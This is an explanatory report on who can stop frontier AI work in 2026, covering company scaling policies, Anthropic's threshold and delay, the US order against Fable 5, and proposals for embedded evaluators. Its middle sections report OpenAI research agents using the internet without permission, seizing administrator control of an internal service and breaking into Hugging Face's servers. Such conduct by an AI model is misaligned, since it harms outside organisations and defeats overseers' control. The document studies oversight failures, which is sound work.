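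The first commitment sets a higher bar for delaying than for resuming. Anthropic has to delay only if there is "clear evidence" that nobody else is close, but it can resume as soon as it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It judges both conditions itself, using what it knows about its rivals' secret work. Amodei has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the clause may never apply. Under the policy, Anthropic would also "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and the same two people would make that decision.

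### The other companies

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a group of senior employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. OpenAI also commits to halting further development of a model that reaches the framework's highest level of danger until the company has worked out what safeguards such a model would need.

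The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has more formal power than anything in Anthropic's policy. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. In October 2025, OpenAI's restructuring agreement with Delaware's attorney general confirmed that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This gives people who don't run the company real authority to halt releases, but OpenAI's worst incidents of 2026 happened in training and internal testing.

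Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) leaves the decision to internal governance bodies. If a model reaches a dangerous capability, Google can't make it generally available until one of these bodies accepts the argument that it is safe. Meta's February 2025 framework is worded more bluntly than Anthropic's current policy. It says the company will stop developing a model that poses a "critical" risk it can't reduce, but Meta's senior leaders decide whether a model has reached that point. xAI said in August 2025 that it would assign employees as "risk owners" and might temporarily shut down a system in an emergency.

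| Company and date of policy | Who decides | Who can veto | Who only advises or is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, normally (July 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody, under the policy | Board, trust, outside reviewers |
| Anthropic, when relying heavily on rivals' risks (July 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust | Outside reviewers |
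| OpenAI (April and October 2025) | Chief executive or a delegate | Board; its safety committee, for releases | Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Internal governance bodies | The same bodies | Government authorities, for some serious risks |
| Meta (February 2025) | Senior leaders | Nobody named | Internal and outside experts |
| xAI (August 2025) | Management, with a risk owner for each risk | Nobody named | Police and other agencies, in an emergency |

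Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said that their safeguards may depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI publicly announces the change and judges that it won't meaningfully increase the risk. Google DeepMind has said that its measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

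### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic seriously tested its policy in November 2026. The threshold for automated research exists because AI that speeds up AI research could bring on every other danger faster than anyone can prepare. A company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could plausibly be a major reason that progress has doubled, with two years' worth happening in one. If a normal year makes models nine times better by some measure of training efficiency and scale, a doubled year makes them 81 times better.

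Version 3.0 merged two earlier research thresholds into one, and Anthropic revised the definition again in April and July. The July revision dealt with a case in which AI greatly accelerates research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress is steady. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the threshold, which is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. The reasoning is defensible, but a company that can redefine a threshold while approaching it has a good deal of control over when the threshold is met.

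Anthropic's August Risk Report covered models up to a cut-off date of 15 July, a week after that revision took effect. The report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by then.

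METR's public review could include only part of its evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader METR study published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate safety concern, but a company protecting its commercial secrets would also say it. Either way, readers had to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

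Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. Anthropic said it based its finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had seen from current ones. Eight days earlier, it had acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. Basing the threshold on a forecast helps with that problem, because the evidence for faster progress arrives only after the research is done. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

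Meeting the threshold didn't trigger a pause. The policy commits Anthropic to:

- run ambitious research projects on security
- keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models
- test its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their inner workings
- become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
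- report on all of this, with outside review.

It also recommends that the industry as a whole do much more, such as making a strong argument that even malicious employees with full access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to meeting those recommendations on its own. In the filing, the company said it was still evaluating what the finding implied.

The announcement somewhat supports the claim that removing the pause would make Anthropic more willing to declare that a threshold had been reached. Under the old policy, the same declaration could have stopped the company's work nine days before its shares began trading. But Anthropic was also writing for investors, who can sue over misleading statements in a filing, so the share sale may have prompted the declaration as much as the new policy did.

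### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company had decided to require better security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) than it had at the time. The delay would give staff time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

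Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

Amodei began his explanation of the training delay with "We recently decided" and didn't name the person or body that made the decision. Under version 3.4 the decision belonged to him and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so they probably made it. Anthropic hasn't said that the board or the trust asked for the delay, voted on it or could have prevented it. It has named better security and alignment as general aims but hasn't published a restart condition that an outsider could check.

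One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would probably expose it. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to give employee-like access might also be able to detect this.

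The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay's length, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research, so staff can keep improving their methods and use them when the run begins.

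The 14-day wait is shorter but could matter more, because it would apply to each new frontier model. Anthropic has so far committed to it only as an experiment. The group estimated that keeping the wait throughout a period of very fast progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

These forecasts come from people who want a much longer pause, and they are highly uncertain. They also measure something other than the main purpose Amodei gave for the delay. If six weeks is enough time to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. Nobody outside the company knows how much security will improve.

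The delay shows that Anthropic was willing to halt something without its rivals. In October, Mowshowitz had taken the share-sale filing to mean that the company wouldn't slow down on its own. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and Anthropic accepted that delay less than two weeks after its stock-market debut. He still opposes a general pause, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. That decision would again depend on what the company's leaders believed.

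### Has a safety body ever overruled its executives?

No AI company's safety committee, board or trust is publicly known to have stopped a training run or a release that the company's executives wanted. The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 appear to have been management decisions. OpenAI's safety committee has the clearest power to act. But when the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

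Executives may drop a plan because they expect the committee to refuse, or agree to a delay after a private conversation, and neither would look like a veto from outside. The lack of a known veto therefore doesn't prove that these committees are useless, but we would also see no vetoes if they never challenged anything. In medicine, published accounts of cases like ALLHAT show how the committee voted, who overruled it and why.

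In the best-known case in AI, a company bypassed its safety body. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. The two companies' joint safety board was supposed to review such tests beforehand. Microsoft at first denied skipping the review, then confirmed to the *New York Times* in 2024 that it had.

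## Two AI halts in 2026 that came from outside the company

In the summer of 2026, people outside OpenAI and Anthropic stopped AI systems that the companies had left running. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. In July the security team at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, shut out an intruder without knowing that it was a group of OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's models went offline less than two days after the warning that led to the government's order, while OpenAI took almost two months to stop its agents after its staff first saw signs of trouble.

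### What OpenAI's staff knew before the attack

In May OpenAI was training several research models that it never planned to release. Late that month, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and some unauthorised internet use, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). More warnings came in June and July from ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test to measure their full abilities. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report.

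| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training are exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no halt |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to agents in an ExploitGym run that are misusing an internal software service | On-call staff advise that the run doesn't need to stop |
| 5 July | The service has crashed, and someone has gained administrator control of it | Responders take it offline and rebuild it; testing resumes on 7 July |
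| 17 July | Hugging Face has suffered a break-in | OpenAI asks whether the break-in affected its own data |
| 19 July | Another alert points to ExploitGym | Responders investigate and begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI's agents probably carried out the break-in | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and blocks the test completely |

The best chance to stop came on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Pausing one test would have had little downside, so even a small risk of serious harm would have justified it. OpenAI's report gives no reason for the on-call staff's advice and doesn't name anyone who would have made the decision if they had advised stopping. The responders probably had enough authority in practice, since they took a whole service offline on 5 July and stopped the test two weeks later.

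The leaders of the 5 July response didn't know about the agents' messages or understand why they mattered, though other people at OpenAI did. They treated the crash as a security problem, so they closed the known hole, removed the exposed credentials and restarted the test. As far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody had to explain why the agents had taken over the service, or show that they wouldn't try again, before the restart. By early 8 July, agents were back on the internet.

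OpenAI also misjudged the later break-in. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and only later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour may not fit the usual safety or security categories and that recognising it may take several specialist teams.

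The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, made the incident the subject of its first brief. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the panel found engineers did not understand the May traffic until an audit in July. The immediate lesson, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

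An outsider with the power to stop the test might have made no difference on 27 June, because someone who read only that day's alert would have known no more than the on-call staff. The restart on 7 July was a better opportunity. Somebody with no interest in finishing the test could have refused to approve the restart until OpenAI explained what its agents had been doing.

### Hugging Face stops the attack

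OpenAI says the break-in happened between 11 and 13 July. About 700 agents took part, according to the investigation that Perez cites. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level control over several groups of servers. Even a committee that could meet the same day might have acted too late to prevent most of the damage.

Hugging Face's security staff, helped by their own AI agents, detected and stopped the activity, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged. They needed nobody's permission because they were defending their own systems. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, still without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer.

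Hugging Face could block the agents from its systems but had no way to stop them running. From 13 to 19 July, the agents returned to OpenAI's networks and gained administrator control of a research cluster. That activity set off the alert on 19 July, and at first OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, and its investigators had found the address of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after the two companies had compared their evidence, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

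Even then, OpenAI needed more than one attempt to stop everything. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another, newly found version from the same family.

The test was blocked about 55 days after the late-May signal, 23 days after the June alert, 15 days after the crash, and one day after the final alert. OpenAI now says some of the early signals should have led to a faster response.

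### Restarting OpenAI's research

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models on research computers for any work that let them run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The conditions for resuming included stronger isolation and monitoring. ExploitGym stayed off, and less risky hacking tests didn't restart automatically.

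OpenAI then paused training for two weeks, partly because it had determined on 7 August that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, which called for a pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), which described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety. The largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, while OpenAI ran smaller ones to gather evidence that its models were behaving as intended.

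OpenAI also wrote a rule for severe alerts. Its monitoring system is meant to alert safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous behaviour. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas the *Challenger* engineers had to prove that the launch would fail.

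An hour would have been fast enough in July, because OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had similar monitoring before the incident but wasn't running it on these tests. Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% as much as the work it covers. The rule also depends on somebody being able to carry out the halt, as the failed automatic shutdown in September showed.

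OpenAI has promised to specify who can pause work after a misalignment incident and who can approve restarting it, which suggests neither was clear enough before. Some of the people who receive alerts work on the research they may have to stop. OpenAI regularly briefed its board's safety committee on the new controls but hasn't said the committee ordered any of the halts.

### Who has examined the decisions

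Outsiders have learned much more about the agents than about the managers. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. But according to Redwood Research, the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out both the May sighting and the response that finally stopped the agents.

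A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour risk giving OpenAI a defence. They want investigators to focus more on management's decisions and the environment OpenAI designed. Studying the agents is still useful for predicting the next incident, but it can't explain why staff restarted the test on 7 July.

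Anthropic also missed such signals. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Filters sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies, under a programme run with the government.

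The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers found the problem almost by accident while stress-testing Fable 5, Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported. A series of prompts had produced information about cyberattacks that the filters should have blocked. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to Nolan (2026). Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic did, which makes the warning look less self-serving but doesn't show that the danger was serious.

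An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the problem was limited and specific, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. The Axios article also cites a source at Anthropic, who described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

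The letter used export controls, the rules that restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off, including Americans. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

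Perez points out that the government hasn't published the order or stated its precise legal basis. President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI a week earlier, but it didn't say who could halt a release, and it expressly declined to require government approval of new models. The power the government used worked quickly, but Congress hadn't designed it for deciding whether an AI model was safe.

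### The evidence and the restart

The government's letter didn't explain its security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, this had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

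Anthropic also objected that applying this standard to all developers would stop nearly all new releases, because it thought none of them could yet make a jailbreak-proof model. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said the process should be set out in law and be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

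Nolan reported that officials had other reasons, including fears about unauthorised Chinese access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that they also complained that Anthropic hadn't taken the matter seriously and had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. When a company dismisses a credible warning, a regulator has good reason to issue an order instead of a request. But the company's attitude isn't evidence about what the model can do, and a halt that depends on that attitude could end when relations improve, even if the model is no safer.

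Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that security experts later disputed Amazon's warning. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, from the newsletter thezvi, concludes that there was no jailbreak. It still argues that the White House needs the power to take such a model offline for a good reason, that officials deserve some deference in an emergency, and that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. It also says Anthropic would plausibly win a legal challenge but couldn't realistically bring one.

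On the public evidence, this looks like a false stop. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and withdrawing it protected very few people if attackers could already get the same help from other models. The government might have had stronger evidence that it couldn't publish, particularly about China. A short halt can be reasonable while officials check an alarming report, but it becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts without anyone outside the government being able to examine the evidence.

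The government let Anthropic restore the models in stages. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, reported that in late June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce.

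Before the restart, Anthropic made commitments about future releases and trained a new filter that blocked the method in the demonstration. But nobody had published in advance what Anthropic needed to show, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter satisfied the government or the political dispute had eased. Blocking one known method would be a weak test, because Anthropic itself expected people to find others. OpenAI had the same problem on 7 July, when it closed the hole its agents had used and they soon found another.

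### A release and an experiment

The June order halted a release and cut off Anthropic's foreign employees' access to the two models, but it didn't require the company to stop training or testing models. That makes it a poor precedent for stopping a dangerous experiment, even though the government acted quickly.

A halt on a model's release can miss more urgent danger inside the company, as OpenAI's experience that summer shows. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that in late June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. A version of GPT-5.6 then took part in the July attack from inside OpenAI's own tests, alongside the research model that did most of the damage.

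The six facts introduced earlier show how differently the two halts worked.

| | OpenAI's agents | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the power to stop | Hugging Face, on its own systems; OpenAI, for the test itself | The US government |
| What they saw | Each company saw part of the attack | A reported jailbreak and perhaps secret intelligence |
| Trigger | An intrusion at Hugging Face; a security alert at OpenAI | Amazon's warning |
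| Signal-to-halt time | About 55 days from the first sighting | Less than two days from Amazon's warning |
| Who could override | Presumably OpenAI's executives, for the test | A court or the president |
| Restart condition | New safeguards, which OpenAI chose and judged itself | Government approval, on terms nobody published |

OpenAI was slow to halt because nobody had put the warning signs together. An independent decision-maker would have helped only if they had received the reports from May, June and July. The government could act quickly against Anthropic because a well-connected company phoned with one simple warning. Officials had no comparable source inside OpenAI, where the signs were scattered among teams that didn't understand them. Even with the power to stop any AI experiment that summer, they would probably have learned of the agents' attack from Hugging Face's announcement.

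### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez's study tries to measure how often people manage to stop AI systems that are doing harm, which two famous cases can't show. He started with about 1,400 incidents, kept 1,213, and found no stop in roughly 80% of those. He fixed the coding rules in advance so that the results couldn't influence them, and two language models then applied the rules to each incident independently.

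The OpenAI case partly fits his finding that people mostly lack a technical way to stop agents, but lack clear authority when the harm is something like fraud. The company could take a server offline, but it had no quick way to halt every test of a given type and is now building one. It was also confused about who should decide, which is a problem of authority, so one incident can involve both gaps. Fable 5 was the reverse of a typical agent case, since Anthropic could switch the model off within hours and the argument was over whether the government had good grounds to demand it.

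Including the roughly 190 excluded incidents would change the main result only a little. The share without a stop would be between about 69%, if all of them had involved one, and about 83%, if none had. The effect of coding mistakes is harder to bound. If each model gets a yes-or-no question wrong for one incident in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 1% of incidents. If half of each model's mistakes come from a shared weakness, both will be wrong about roughly 5%, and their agreement will make those answers look reliable. Some shared weaknesses are likely, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text.

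Judging whether somebody could have stopped a system is also harder than judging whether somebody did. A short account of a fraud or a car crash may not mention who had access to the controls or how much time they had, and a language model may guess plausibly at the missing details. Perez's split between missing authority and missing technical means depends on these judgements, so it is less certain than the 80% figure.

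A system that someone stops before it hurts anybody usually never enters a record of AI harm. If a reporter doesn't mention that an engineer shut a system down, the models will probably code the incident as having no stop. Both problems make stops look rarer than they are.

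## Proposals and laws that would give outsiders a stop

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside safety assessors work inside their companies, but neither promised them the power to stop anything. Several proposals would give outsiders that power, by contract or by law, and a few existing laws come close to doing so.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to it the same day. Amodei wanted evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff.

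Outsiders had usually tested models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. An outsider who could read OpenAI's internal reports and talk to its staff would have had a chance to connect the warnings from May, June and July.

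Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but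 argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise, because each team gets only the access its assignment needs.

Neither company has announced that an evaluator can halt a training run, a test or a release. The evaluators' main power is to publish, and the companies limit that power. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can remove confidential information, as it did with most of the best evidence in METR's October assessment. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

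Apollo has a similar right at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask it to cut confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This guards against gossip, but if an engineer tells Apollo about an ignored alarm, Apollo may need OpenAI's cooperation to make it public. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

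The arrangements also differ in how well they protect evaluators from capture, in which evaluators start to serve the company they are meant to check. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR has its own funding, with commitments of about $71 million raised in six months. Accenture's independence is harder to judge because it helps businesses adopt AI and, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see. A company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave after an embarrassing report.

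Few organisations can do this work, which is partly why METR appears on both companies' lists. This overlap increases the damage a leak could do, since one evaluator may know the secrets of two rivals. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but a company could reasonably cite such incidents as a reason not to share more.

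### The White House accord and internal audit

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The sixth was Nvidia, which makes the chips the others train their models on.

Mascellino describes the accord's four layers of control. Staff monitor a model during training and use, and an internal team checks that their monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then checks the monitoring independently. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord doesn't explicitly authorize the committee or the auditor to order a halt, though a committee with that job might well do so. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

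The second layer resembles a proposal by the governance researcher Jonas Schuett in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board instead of its chief executive. Schuett argued that they could find weak safety practices, give directors more accurate information about the risks and give whistleblowers someone to talk to.

This would help most when warnings are scattered across several teams, as OpenAI's were in the summer of 2026. Auditors who could read every team's reports might have noticed the pattern and told the board without asking management. But Schuett warned that management could capture the auditors too. Auditors also generally report on whether a system of controls works, which is slower than watching an experiment. Somebody else then has to act on what they find.

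### A halt that any worker can start

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes a staged pause for a single project to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Any worker could start a halt, but a longer halt would need approval from more senior people.

The staging makes sense because a short halt loses so little. In the earlier example, cancelling an experiment lost 10 and a disaster lost 1,000, so cancelling was worthwhile at a risk above 1%. Suppose a one-day halt loses only 0.1, and a review that day would catch nine dangers out of ten and never cancel safe work. Catching a danger saves 990, which is the 1,000 a disaster would lose minus the 10 lost by cancelling the experiment. The one-day halt is then worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 1 in 9,000.

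Unlike the engineers on the *Challenger* call, a worker can therefore act on a suspicion without first persuading a manager, even if that suspicion would never justify cancelling the project.

False stops would still add up in a large organisation. If each of 500 workers had a 0.1% chance of mistakenly starting a halt on any given day, somebody would do so on about 39% of days. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and a good reason to keep the first stage short and let workers compare evidence before extending the halt.

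If a halt expires unless senior managers approve an extension, the people with the most to lose by stopping still control every long halt. OpenAI's July restart shows the risk, since staff resumed testing before they understood the agents. An outsider could control the later stages of a halt instead, or work could stay stopped until somebody independent approved a restart.

### A supervisor who can stop the work

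Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving that outsider a contract. They accept the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors but argue that it leaves out the features that make bank supervision work. A bank can't cut off its supervisor's pay, and the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and finally to real penalties.

Their supervisor would be a team inside each laboratory, paid from a fund to which all the participating laboratories contribute. An independent body would run the fund. The contract would include a short, published list of actions that the supervisor could stop:

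- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox.

A concern would go first to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to the board, and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the authority to stop an experiment wouldn't report to the chief executive, and the laboratory couldn't dismiss them. In an emergency, the supervisor could order a short stop that only the independent body could extend. The laboratory would have the right to a fast appeal, and every override would go on the public record with a name and a reason. The supervisor's decisions not to act would also be recorded and reviewed, to guard against the kind of inaction that preceded Credit Suisse's collapse.

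The emergency stop is essential. OpenAI's agents gained control of servers at Hugging Face within a day, so an escalation path that allowed even one day per step would have finished after the damage was done. Rosenbacke and colleagues leave it to the contract to specify the time limits, how long an emergency stop would last and how much evidence it would need.

Their list also might not have covered OpenAI's most important mistake, which was restarting its hacking test on 7 July. The company believed the agents were inside a sandbox, so it hadn't decided to let them operate outside one. Adding "restarting work after an unexplained incident" to the list would cover that decision.

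The independent body is the least finished part of the design. It has to decide the hardest cases and whether to extend emergency stops, but the paper outlines a group of five to seven members who judge companies' written answers about who controls their systems and update those judgements every six months. The outline specifically rules out the body acting as a regulator or evaluating models. A group set up that way would struggle to decide overnight whether a training run should stay halted.

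The outline includes safeguards against capture. No contributor could provide more than 20% of the money, so the body would need at least five contributors. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. Supervisors would also have to wait before taking a job at a laboratory. The wait would protect their independence but could worsen the shortage of qualified people, since many experts will want to keep the option of working at a laboratory.

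Contracts are weakest when a company decides to leave. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a laboratory facing a stop on years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They suggest that insurers, investors, cloud providers and customers should refuse to deal with unsupervised laboratories, but they think only a law will bind unwilling ones. The stops would take effect only once a set number of laboratories had signed. This addresses the objection to pausing alone, but it lets a few holdouts block the arrangement.

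For now, they ask only that laboratories publish who holds each power, how long each model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they may benefit if the idea spreads.

### What the law allows in late 2026

Few governments have written rules for stopping AI. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies how to coordinate a halt, what evidence to preserve or when work may restart. The count gives a major statute the same weight as a minor guideline, and it leaves out general powers such as the export controls that took Fable 5 offline. But it suggests that officials who want to stop an AI system will often have to use a law written for another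 purpose.

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission one of the strongest of these powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, by requiring a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

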